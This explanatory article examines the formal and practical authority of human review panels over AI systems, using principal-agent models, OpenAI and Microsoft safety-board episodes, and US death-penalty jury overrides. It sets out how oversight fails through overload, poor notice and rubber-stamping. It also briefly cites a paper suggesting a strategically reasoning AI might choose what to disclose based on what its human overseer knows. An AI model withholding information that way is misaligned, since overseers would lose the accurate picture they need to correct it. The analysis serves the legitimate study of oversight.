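# Formal and Practical Authority of Human Review Panels over AI Decisions

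## What are formal and practical authority, and what do review panels review?

Human review panels examine decisions that AI systems make or help make about people, and decisions by companies and public agencies about whether to use such systems. Some panels sit inside a company or government department, some are courts, and some are committees of outside experts. A panel's formal authority is what a law, charter or contract allows it to do, and its practical authority is how much it affects decisions. The two can differ, because a panel may never get the chance to use its right to stop a decision, and decision-makers may follow an advisory panel's advice in every case.

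Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran a panel that had the first of these problems. In a statement for the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, that reviews the most capable new models before their first release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald in June 2024 that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. According to his second-hand account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft's spokesman disputed this, saying that the India tests had used no OpenAI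 model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (April 2026), supports Kokotajlo's main claim. It found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Indian users in 2022 and had bypassed the board.

The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, in London, is the reverse case. According to JCPC's *The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council Beginners Guide*, it is the highest court of appeal for a number of Commonwealth countries, crown dependencies and British overseas territories, and in the 1920s it was said to be the final court for more than a quarter of the world's population. Formally, its judgments are advice to the monarch, as Privy Council Papers' *The Judicial Committee* explains. But in *British Coal Corporation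 v The King* (1935), Viscount Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, called it "unknown and unthinkable" that the King in Council should not give effect to the committee's report.

### The right to decide and the control of what happens

The standard terms for this difference come from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. "Practical authority" is a plainer name for real authority. In their opening example, an ordinary company's shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny. They explain this gap between formal and real authority by who holds the information.

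Whether a panel has practical authority depends on what would have happened if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This is harder to establish than how often the panel gets its way. For example, if an advisory committee always recommends what the minister has already decided to do, the minister follows its advice every time, but the committee controls nothing. A safety board that has never used its veto may be powerless, or it may have a great deal of power that doesn't show in its minutes, because engineers drop every project they expect it to reject.

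The right and the control can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| Formal authority | Practical authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A tribunal rehears a refused benefit claim and grants it, and the agency pays. |
| Yes | No | A safety board has to approve new models, but hears of one from users' complaints. |
| No | Yes | The Judicial Committee advises the Crown, and the Crown always follows. |
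| No | No | A consultative group sends an agency a critical report, and the agency files it. |

The table simplifies. The same panel may control small decisions but not large ones, or lose practical authority in a busy year. When a panel lacks practical authority, someone or something else has it, possibly the AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recommending an action from executing it, and adds that a system may influence the person who holds the decision rights. For example, a risk score has no right to detain anyone, but if the judge who has that right always follows the score, the score belongs in the third row of the table with the Judicial Committee.

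### One person's case, or the whole system

"Human oversight" is a name for two quite different jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One job of a review panel is to check a single output about a person, such as a benefit refused, a post removed or a defendant scored as high risk. The reviewer looks at that person's file and judges whether the output is right. The other job is to decide, using test results, whether anyone should build, deploy or release the system. In Microsoft's account of its joint board, for example, the two companies set capability thresholds in advance, and a model that reaches one triggers a review. The companies' own teams then prepare documents for the board on how they have identified, measured and managed the risks.

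A release board can do its job well and still approve a system that gives many people wrong answers. If a system errs in one case out of a hundred, the board may reasonably judge that it does better than the clerks it replaces, but one claimant in a hundred still gets a wrong decision. Nor can anyone judge a system by its appeals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that people may not file an objection because they do not know the procedure or fear that it will count against them, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence of a good system.

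The power to correct individual outputs also does not include power over the system, or vice versa. A caseworker who may correct any output usually has no say over whether the agency keeps the software, and her corrections do not stop it from repeating the same mistake. A board that may hold back a release seldom has any way to hear an individual claimant's complaint.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out terms that engineers and lawyers use for human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each decision. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its aggregate performance. Over-the-loop review can handle many decisions but detects harm to individuals late, so the paper recommends combining over-the-loop approval of the system, monitoring while it runs, and case-by-case review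 where large sums or vulnerable people are involved.

Organisations that promise a human in the loop do not always say whether they mean formal or practical authority. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises developers for using the phrase to reassure people with little examination of what the human does. One reason it gives for the vagueness is that where a regulation excluded systems in which a human played a role, developers had an incentive to say that a system had a human in the loop without saying more.

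### From comment to replacement

The weakest right a panel can have is the right to comment. The decision-maker must hear the panel but may then go ahead without responding. The panel's position is slightly stronger if the decision-maker must give reasons for rejecting its recommendation. Both are forms of advisory power, because the decision-maker can still decide otherwise.

A power to delay falls in between. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. A panel with a veto can block a proposal permanently but cannot replace it. The strongest panels can also replace the decision under review with their own. Veto and replacement are binding powers, meaning the panel has a right to have its conclusion carried out.

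A single organisation may hand out several of these at once. The safety framework that OpenAI published in December 2023, as ETV Bharat reported it, had an advisory group that reviewed safety reports and sent them on, a leadership that decided, and a board of directors with the right to reverse the leadership's decision. (The company announced a separate safety and security committee the following year.)

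A release that needs the panel's approval is blocked if the panel stays silent, whereas if the panel only has a right to reverse, the release goes ahead and the panel has to find out about the decision, form a view and act, perhaps when customers already have the product. These powers can look much the same on paper. An approval rule is safer, although the India tests suggest that it too fails once somebody goes ahead without asking.

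### Overrides, approval rates and rubber stamps

Overriding a decision or recommendation means setting it aside. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, a reviewer can override a machine's output by refusing, modifying or replacing it. A panel's approval rate is the share of reviewed decisions that it lets stand, so a panel that overrides 30 of 1,000 decisions has an approval rate of 97 per cent.

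We can conclude little from the 97 per cent figure alone. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that when most outputs go through unchanged, the model may be performing well or the review may be a formality. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a blunter test, under which an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, even if the process document describes the role as review.

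A record with no overrides is strong evidence of missed errors only when the reviewer has seen many cases. Suppose a system errs in one case in a hundred, and the cases are independent. The chance that it makes no errors in 1,000 cases is less than one in 20,000, so a reviewer who overrode none of them has almost certainly missed some. Over 20 cases the chance is about 82 per cent, so the absence of overrides is little evidence of missed errors. A board that reviews a handful of new models a year sees too few cases for its approval rate to show, except rarely, whether it is missing errors.

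A high override rate does not prove that reviews are good either, since reviewers may be overturning the wrong decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore recommends examining individual cases closely alongside such figures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a more direct test, in which known errors are planted among the cases to count how many the reviewers catch.

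Rubber-stamping means approving something without independently judging its merits. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives an extreme example from Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham. Officers in an active conflict approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. They neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the target.

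Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and the European Union's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency. Automation bias overlaps with rubber-stamping, but an officer who has only twenty seconds to review a decision is rubber-stamping whether or not he trusts the machine. Automation bias can also affect careful reviewers, such as a dermatologist who studies a photograph and forms a judgement but is still swayed by the AI's answer.

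### Seven questions to put to a panel

Several recent works list what reviewers need before a power on paper is of any use to them, and the lists largely agree. They are not experimental results. Kasneci and Kasneci call their own paper a perspective piece and offer no new measurements, and *LAAF* notes that independent evaluation of oversight mechanisms has taken place mostly under simulated conditions. None of this work shows that every condition is necessary, or that a panel which meets them all will go on to use its power. The conditions are best treated as a checklist for reading cases:

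1. Notice: does the panel hear of the decision before it takes effect?
2. Information: does it see the evidence, or only what the people under review choose to pass on?
3. Time: is there enough of it to form a view?
4. Expertise: can the members tell a good decision from a bad one?
5. Staff: does anyone work for the panel, to run tests and read files?
6. Protection: can the people it rules against remove its members?
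7. Enforcement: who carries out its conclusion?

Notice comes first because the rest are useless without it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter, as Silicon UK reported. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the same board, testified in 2026 to its "extreme concern" at a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Neither woman is neutral. Toner had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who brought the lawsuit in which she testified. But both said that the board was not told before the release.

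Notice can also fail earlier, when somebody decides that a case need not go to the panel. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

A panel that does get notice may still depend on others for its facts. Toner also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". Even when nobody lies, a panel without its own staff has little to check documents against if the teams under review write them, as they do for the Deployment Safety Board. Lack of time makes this worse. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors, or outside members of a thesis jury, usually have to approve the finished document if they waited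 for it before getting involved.

Sources disagree somewhat about the expertise reviewers need. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls for a reviewer who can do the task unaided and who keeps in practice. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for reviewers who know how AI systems fail but aren't experts in the task. The stricter standard seems right for checking a single diagnosis, and the looser one may be enough for monitoring a system across thousands of diagnoses.

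Protection and enforcement are hard to separate, and OpenAI's board had trouble with both in November 2023. The board used its formal power to dismiss Altman, but staff pushed back and Murati feared that the company would collapse. Within days Altman had his job back, and Toner and others had left the board. The directors had the power and the will to dismiss him, but they didn't have people who would carry out the decision and bear its consequences.

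A panel's authority can be enforced without a court or police force. For the Judicial Committee, a constitutional convention is enough. Where an AI system acts quickly, enforcement may depend on a working switch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* asks for logged drills that measure how long it takes to halt the system, and for the halt to happen before the consequences.

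## Why do panels that may override a decision so often approve it?

A panel that knows little about a case usually does best to approve it, even when it has the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole showed why with a mathematical model. They had in mind company hierarchies and pairs such as a thesis adviser and a student, but the reasoning also applies to many review panels.

### The model

In the model, a principal holds the formal authority, and an agent looks into the options and proposes one. Here the principal is the review panel, and the agent is whoever submits the case, such as a company that wants to release an AI system.

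The two parties can carry out one of several projects, or none. At the start, neither party can tell the projects apart. One project is best for the panel and one is best for the agent, though these may be the same project. Doing nothing brings both parties zero, and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than that.

Both parties then try to learn the payoffs of every project. The agent succeeds with probability e and the panel with probability E, and a party that fails learns nothing. Either can raise its own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. An agent that has learned the payoffs proposes its favourite project, and the panel decides.

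Congruence, α, measures how well the two sides' aims match. It is the fraction of the panel's best payoff that the panel can expect from the agent's favourite project. The paper describes a simpler special case in which only two projects are worth considering, one that gives the panel its full payoff and one that gives it nothing. In that case, α is the chance that both sides prefer the same project.

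The panel's expected payoff is:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

B is the value to the panel of its preferred project. An informed panel picks that project whatever the agent proposes, which gives E·B. If only the agent is informed, the panel approves the agent's proposal, which is worth α·B on average, giving (1 − E)·e·α·B. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The last term, g(E), measures the panel's effort to become informed.

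An uninformed panel can refuse a proposal and get zero, choose another project blindly and expect less than zero, or approve the proposal and expect α·B, which is more than zero. So it approves, and a perfectly conscientious panel would do the same if it knew no more.

### Two panels with the same power

In the special case with two relevant projects, suppose that B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.7. If E is 0.8, the panel's payoff before the cost of review is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 100, or 92.6. The panel overrides the agent when the panel is informed, the agent makes a proposal and the two disagree, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 21.6 per cent, of cases. The table compares this with a panel whose E is 0.1.

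| | E = 0.8 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff before the cost of review | 92.6 | 66.7 |
| Cases in which the panel overrides | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Cases in which a proposal the panel would have rejected goes through | 5.4% | 24.3% |
| Approval rate among proposals | 76% | 97% |

Both panels have the same formal power. The one with E at 0.1 rarely uses it, because it rarely knows enough to want to.

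The panel may still be right to stay ignorant. Moving from 0.1 to 0.8 gains it 25.9, so it should not investigate further if the extra effort outweighs that gain. The gain also shrinks as proposals improve, and would be only about 10 if α were 0.95. A panel therefore has less reason to check an agent whose proposals are usually good, which is a problem if the few bad ones do serious harm.

The example assumes that a wrong proposal does the panel no harm beyond the missed opportunity, which is often false of AI. If a wrong proposal would instead bring a loss of 300, the expected value of approving blindly would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so the uninformed panel should refuse. With the other numbers unchanged, refusal is better when the loss exceeds about 233. Aghion and Tirole note in a similar case that even an uninformed principal can use its formal authority to get information, by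 withholding approval until the agent produces verifiable evidence that the project is not the harmful one. A release board that doesn't understand a model can do the same, provided it is prepared to refuse.

### How panels lose control

The most familiar cause is overload. In the model, a superior with many subordinates must divide her attention among them. Suppose the burden of review rises with the square of the total effort, and a panel with one submission would choose an E of 0.8. With eight submissions, it would choose 0.1 for each. This moves the panel from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one, even though its charter has not changed.

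AI can increase a review panel's workload even as it lowers the error rate. If an agency's clerks make 100 decisions a week and get 10 per cent wrong, the panel has ten errors to find. If software then makes 400 decisions a week and gets 5 per cent wrong, the panel has twenty errors to find and a quarter of the time for each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity and that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so checking a very accurate system can require more resources than checking a poor one.

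*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. It recommends reviewing actions in batches and requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. It would also relax the approval requirements for systems that prove reliable. This makes sense in the model, where a higher α makes checking less worthwhile, but somebody has to keep measuring reliability once checks are rarer.

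Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole describe a version of the model in which the principal starts to investigate only when a proposal arrives, so each day of investigation delays the project's benefits. Suppose that α is 0.7 and that each day of study gives the panel a one-in-ten chance of learning the truth. If we ignore interest, the panel should approve without any check when the product will be obsolete within about 23 days. If α is 0.95, the threshold rises to about 190 days. A panel is therefore more likely to give only a cursory review to an AI model that its maker will soon replace.

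Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent whose project would not suit the principal might submit it late to reduce the chance of being overruled, and that the principal might therefore treat lateness as a reason to examine the project more closely. They do not develop this idea formally.

Starting a project before its review has much the same effect as submitting it late. If a superior can only stop a project that is already running, she will do so only when the project does more harm than stopping it would. A panel with the right to withdraw an AI system from use may therefore knowingly leave in place a mediocre system that it would have rejected beforehand.

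Some superiors deliberately let through decisions they dislike. Agents who expect to be overruled put in less effort, so a superior who deals with many agents can gain from a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the superior knows what she is letting through. A safety board might approve small updates that it mildly dislikes in the hope that developers will work harder on the next ones. Its approval rate would not distinguish it from a board that has stopped reading small cases and will not notice when one turns out to be serious.

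Splitting authority among several superiors can strengthen or weaken oversight. If a safety board, a legal department and a product committee want different things and can each veto a release, a veto becomes more likely and each body has more reason to investigate for itself. But if they decide together, the developer may be able to play them off against each other. Murati's testimony describes something similar at OpenAI, where a model skipped the safety board and she was told the reason was that the lawyers had agreed.

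A requirement that all superiors agree before they intervene also protects the agent. If five members would each vote to override a bad proposal with probability 0.8, independently of one another, all five would do so only about a third of the time. (Other voting rules give quite different results.)

### Why closer review can backfire

More checking is not always better, because it reduces the agent's incentive to become informed. In the model, the agent earns its full private benefit, b, from its own work only when the panel does not choose for itself, so its reward for becoming informed is proportional to (1 − E)·b. That is 90 per cent of b when E is 0.1, but only 20 per cent when E is 0.8. The worked example kept e at 0.9 in both cases, which makes the more watchful panel look better than it should, because a real agent would respond by working less.

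With these numbers, the panel at 0.8 would still do better, since it gets 80 even if the agent does nothing. A panel that interferes a lot but learns little may do worse. If E is 0.4 and the agent's e falls to 0.3 as a result, its payoff before the cost of review is 52.6, compared with 66.7 for the panel that hardly investigates.

The agent also withholds any information that would make the panel's investigation easier. If the panel becomes informed, its choice will suit the agent too with probability 0.7. If the panel stays uninformed, the agent gets its way whenever it is informed itself, which has probability 0.9. In general, a subordinate in the model withholds such information when congruence is lower than e. More congruent aims would make the agent more open, but then the panel would need the information less.

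Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always let its superiors become somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded superior cannot interfere much and her subordinates know it. They add that it would be even better for her to commit to spending her time on leisure, but nobody would believe her. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this point to AI and suggests that an AI system able to reason strategically might decide what to share based on what it believes the human knows.

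Aghion and Tirole contrast their 1997 model with monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. In monitoring, more checking makes people behave better. A panel that checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised is monitoring, and should probably check often. But if the panel redesigns the developer's product, the situation is closer to the 1997 model, and the developer may stop looking for good designs.

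### How well does the model fit?

An AI system need not have interests of its own. Economists normally assume a conflict of interest, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the agent has a private benefit such as perks or a better career. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) replaces this conflict with misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning that a system's dispositions may depart from its user's aims even if it wants nothing. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that anyone who wants to correct a system through incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as a person would.

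The explanation of why panels approve proposals still holds despite this objection, because it depends only on α, the chance that the proposal is what an informed panel would have chosen, and not on why the proposal might be wrong. The predictions about effort and candour are less secure because they assume an agent that anticipates the panel's behaviour and responds to it, and a simple risk score does neither.

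The developer who submits a system for approval often fits the role of agent better, because it has money at stake, decides how much testing to do, and chooses what to show the panel. For individual decisions, the people who configure the software may have a similar role. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Even a manager who studies the proposed options carefully has no say over those the system left out.

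The reviewer is also an employee, and Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rearranged the model to reflect this. The organisation is the principal, a human worker is the agent, and an AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E. As the AI improves, the worker puts in less effort and may, in the paper's phrase, "fall asleep at the wheel". If the worker gets 70 per cent of her full benefit from the AI's choice, raising E from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces her incentive to study a case from 65 to about 34 per cent of the full benefit when she has the final say, and from 50 to 5 per cent when the AI has it. The right to decide keeps her more attentive but doesn't stop the decline. The paper is short and theoretical, with no data on actual workers.

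*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) finds that a reviewer may rationally accept an AI's answer even when her own would be more accurate, if the gain from overriding is not worth the effort. Organisations could pay reviewers for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who described this problem, think some organisations may respond by dropping human review or by choosing less reliable systems that keep people alert, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

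Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Checking harder improves the result only when the AI is wrong, so a reviewer paid for each correct answer gains little from it when errors are rare. In their simplest example of reviewer effort, getting a reviewer to catch half of the errors takes a reward of 10 units per correct answer if the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases, and 100 units if it errs in 0.5 per cent. More elaborate payment rules based only on accuracy may slow this increase, but the payment needed still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

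Each member of a panel may also leave the reading to the others. Suppose a reviewer would choose an E of 0.8 when working alone. If five such reviewers share the benefit equally but each bears the full burden of their own reading, Aghion and Tirole's formula for equal partners implies that each will choose an E of only about 0.1, and the chance that at least one of them is informed falls to about 42 per cent. Larger panels do better when the limit is time rather than motivation. If no member can get above 0.1 however hard they try, the chance that at least one is informed is about 41 per cent for a panel of five, compared with 10 per cent for a lone reviewer.

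AI tools may change who joins a panel. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review, where each reviewer can decline, accept and do the work, or accept and let an AI do it. Once the AI is good enough, less conscientious people who used to decline begin to accept, so the journal has more reviewers but gets less effort from each on average.

### What an approval rate can prove

Suppose two panels each review 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and each panel overrides 30. One panel reads carefully, while the other picks its 30 at random and so catches 1.5 of the errors on average. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that overturning a correct decision produces a wrong one.

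| | Careful panel | Random panel |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Errors corrected | 28 | 1.5 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 2 | 28.5 |
| Wrong decisions after the review | 24 | 77 |

The random panel has the same approval rate, but more decisions are wrong after its review than before. If we also know how many of the original decisions were wrong, the approval rate limits how many errors a panel can have corrected. If 50 of 1,000 decisions were wrong and the panel overrode 30, it corrected at most 30 errors and let at least 20 through. It may have corrected none, since all 30 overrides could have been of correct decisions.

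The approval rate can also make a panel look weaker than it is, if weak proposals never reach a formal decision. One example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for secret surveillance. U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, and modified the orders in eight of them. But the government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before the final application, and the same report separately counts what happened to the drafts, including those for physical searches. Of 257 drafts, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. So the court approved about 97 per cent of final applications without changes, compared with 61 per cent of drafts.

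Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained to the Senate how this happens. A staff lawyer reviews the draft, questions the government by telephone and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then tell the government what the judge is inclined to do, and the government may amend the application, drop it or ask for a hearing. In three months of 2013, 24.4 per cent of matters involved substantive changes that resulted from the court's inquiries or actions. Walton warned that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call. The figures do not show whether the court asked for the right changes, or how much surveillance it ought to have refused.

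### Better ways to measure practical authority

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the planted errors that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. An organisation can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy on a large scale but may produce mistakes that look artificial. It can also reuse real errors that somebody has already corrected. These are hard to recognise without doing the check, but there may be few of them.

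Planted errors can also solve the payment problem. In the illustration above, if errors are planted in 5 per cent of cases, a bonus of 10 units for each one caught keeps a reviewer catching half of the AI's mistakes, no matter how accurate the AI becomes. This result assumes that reviewers are rational and know the rules. The paper's experiments used real survey and protein data but simulated how reviewers respond to payment. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 11 of 20 planted errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

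Panels can be compared if cases are assigned to them at random. Otherwise, a panel that overrides 12 per cent of decisions may simply get harder cases than one that overrides 3 per cent. With random assignment, a large difference over many cases must come mostly from the panels. The difference does not show which panel is right, so someone must also check a sample of the results. Where the law and the stakes allow it, an agency could also send some cases through without review. Comparing the final decisions in reviewed and unreviewed cases would show what the panel changes, which is the closest one can get to measuring practical authority.

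*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This is meant as a safeguard, but it also shows how often reviewers abandon their own answer for the machine's. The paper also recommends written reasons when reviewers agree with the machine, and audits of a sample of these agreements. In the example of the two panels, an auditor who re-examined 200 approved decisions would expect to find about five errors from the careful panel and ten from the random one.

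Time per case is easy to record, and it works best for detecting inadequate review. Nobody can review a long file in twenty seconds, but a reviewer who keeps it open for twenty minutes may not be reading it. The number of cases reviewed is even weaker evidence of careful review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when programmers approve large volumes of AI-written code, the volume doesn't show how closely they reviewed it, which defects they missed, or whether the review changed any verdict.

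Release boards need other methods, because a board that reviews only five models a year would probably notice a fake sixth. It can keep each draft submission alongside the final one, and record which changes the developer made, when, and at whose request. It should also record proposals that the developer dropped, since Aghion and Tirole warn that any count of overrulings has to allow for projects that agents hold back. They also suggest looking at whom people in an organisation try to win over. If the managers who want a launch take their case to the chief executive and only send the safety board a copy, the chief executive probably makes the decision.

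## How have the right to decide and the power to decide come apart in courts?

Courts keep better records than most review panels of who recommended what and who overruled whom. For more than forty years, juries in Florida and Alabama advised judges on whether to impose the death penalty, and judges could ignore the advice. Alabama modelled its procedure on Florida's, yet judges in the two states came to treat the advice very differently. In Germany and China, lay judges have a vote, but it seldom changes the result. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council formally only gives advice, but its advice is always followed.

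### Two states with advisory juries

For a century before 1972, a Florida jury's vote for mercy bound the judge. That year, in *Furman v. Georgia*, the US Supreme Court struck down the existing death-penalty laws because they allowed arbitrary sentences. *Death-to-Life Overrides* (Radelet and Mello, 1992) describes how Florida's legislators wrongly took the ruling to mean that judges had to pass sentence. The state senate wanted a jury's vote for life to stay binding, while the lower house wanted no jury at sentencing. A committee of both houses settled on a jury that would recommend a sentence and a judge who could override it in either direction.

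The new law did not say how much weight the judge should give the jury's recommendation. When Mack Tedder was tried for shooting his mother-in-law, the jury took 16 minutes to recommend life imprisonment. The judge, whose only extra evidence was a report of an earlier conviction for breaking and entering, sentenced him to death. In *Tedder v. State* (1975), the Florida Supreme Court changed the sentence to life and held that a jury's recommendation deserved "great weight". A judge could impose death against it only if the facts were so clear that "virtually no reasonable person could differ".

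Alabama's law required the judge only to "consider" the jury's verdict, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Harris v. Alabama* (1995; text at FindLaw). Louise Harris had arranged her husband's murder, and the judge sentenced her to death after the jury voted 7 to 5 for life in prison. She argued that judges could reject the jury's advice arbitrarily if the law did not fix its weight. There was some evidence for this, as one Alabama judge had written that he gave a jury "great weight" while another had asked only whether there was a "reasonable basis" for rejecting its verdict. Eight justices held that because the Constitution, as they then read it, let a judge sentence alone, a state could also tell the judge to consider a jury's advice and trust him to weigh it properly. Justice Stevens dissented and would have made Florida's standard compulsory.

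### How often judges overrode the juries

In her 2013 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Woodward v. Alabama*, Justice Sotomayor gave the number of cases in both states in which a judge imposed death after a jury had voted for life.

| | Florida | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 89 | 30 |
| 1990s | 26 | 44 |
| 2000 to 2013 | 0 | 26 |

Judges could also impose a life sentence when the jury recommended death, and in Florida they often did. *The Predictable Disarray* (Radelet and Cohen, 2017) counts 166 Florida defendants sentenced to death against a jury's advice, the last of them in 1999. *The Death Penalty in Alabama* (2011), by the Equal Justice Initiative, which campaigns against the override, counts 87 Florida overrides to life, or about a third of the state's total. In Alabama it counts 98 overrides to death and nine to life.

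The counts of overrides to life are probably too low. Florida's Supreme Court automatically reviews death sentences but not life sentences, and nobody kept a central list, so Radelet and Mello had to find their 51 cases through lawyers and newspaper clippings. By the late 1990s, overrides to life seem to have become more common in Florida than overrides to death. Prosecutors surveyed for the Florida Senate's *A Survey of the Jury's Role in Sentencing in Death Penalty Cases* (2001) reported 15 overrides to life and four to death over five years, though the Senate's staff called the data approximate.

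None of these counts includes the life verdicts that judges accepted, so they do not give an approval rate. In *Harris*, Justice Stevens pointed out that Alabama judges had by then overridden juries to impose death in 47 cases and to impose life in only five. The majority replied that nobody knew how many of the life verdicts that judges accepted would have been death sentences without the jury's advice. Stevens thought this was irrelevant because the proper comparison was with sentencing by juries, the practice in most states with the death penalty.

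Stevens and the majority each had a point, but they were making different comparisons. Stevens's comparison shows what defendants lost because the judge had the last word. The majority's would show how much practical authority the jury had, but it requires information that a count of overrides cannot provide.

### Did "great weight" make the difference?

The wording of the two rules does not seem to explain the contrast. *Tedder* was already in force throughout the 1980s, when Florida judges overrode three times as many life verdicts as Alabama judges did. Florida had roughly three times as many people, so the two states overrode juries at about the same rate per resident under very different rules.

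The Florida Supreme Court began to apply its own rule more strictly. Radelet and Mello report that it upheld 11 of the 15 overrides it reviewed in 1984 and 1985, but only two of 11 in 1986 and 1987. By the end of 1991 it had reversed 101 of 136. One of its justices wrote that the reversal rate should lead trial judges to rely less on their own weighing of the evidence. New overrides then became rare and finally stopped. According to the Florida Senate's report, witnesses before a state commission attributed the decline to the high reversal rate, though the report adds that they were speculating. Totals by decade are too coarse to show whether they were right, but the timing fits their explanation much better than one based on the wording of *Tedder*.

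Alabama provides a partial test, because its Supreme Court later moved some way towards Florida's rule. After *Harris*, it held that judges must treat a jury's vote for life as a mitigating circumstance (a reason for leniency) and, if they reject it, explain why in writing. The Equal Justice Initiative says that the appeal courts hardly enforced this rule, and that in 57 of the 98 overrides to death the judge had not treated the vote as mitigating. That figure overstates the defiance, since judges had made about three-quarters of the 98 overrides before the rule existed. Still, judges went on overriding even unanimous juries. In 2011 one sentenced Courtney Lockhart, an Iraq war veteran, to death after all 12 jurors had voted for life.

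A duty to give reasons had a similar weakness. Judges in both states had to set out written findings when they imposed death, and in Florida the Supreme Court reviewed those findings against a demanding standard. Florida judges were also supposed to give written findings when they spared someone the jury had condemned. Radelet and Mello found that they seldom did, and the reason is probably that no higher court would automatically review those sentences.

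### Elections, jury votes and what the judge knew

The states also differed in how they chose their judges. Alabama's trial judges run for office in partisan elections every six years, and Sotomayor concluded that only electoral pressure had any empirical support as an explanation for the state's record. She cited a regression analysis that found overrides correlated with election years in most of the counties concerned. One judge admitted that voters' reactions had "some impact", and another ran advertisements naming people he had sentenced to death.

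Comparing election years with other years provides weaker evidence that elections influenced overrides. The Equal Justice Initiative notes that overrides produced 30 per cent of Alabama's new death sentences in 2008, an election year, and 7 per cent in 1997, a non-election year, but also that they produced half in 1991, when Alabama had no general election. The yearly numbers are small enough that chance could change them considerably. Elections may well explain why such a large share of Alabama's overrides imposed death sentences, but they are less helpful in explaining why Florida's overrides stopped.

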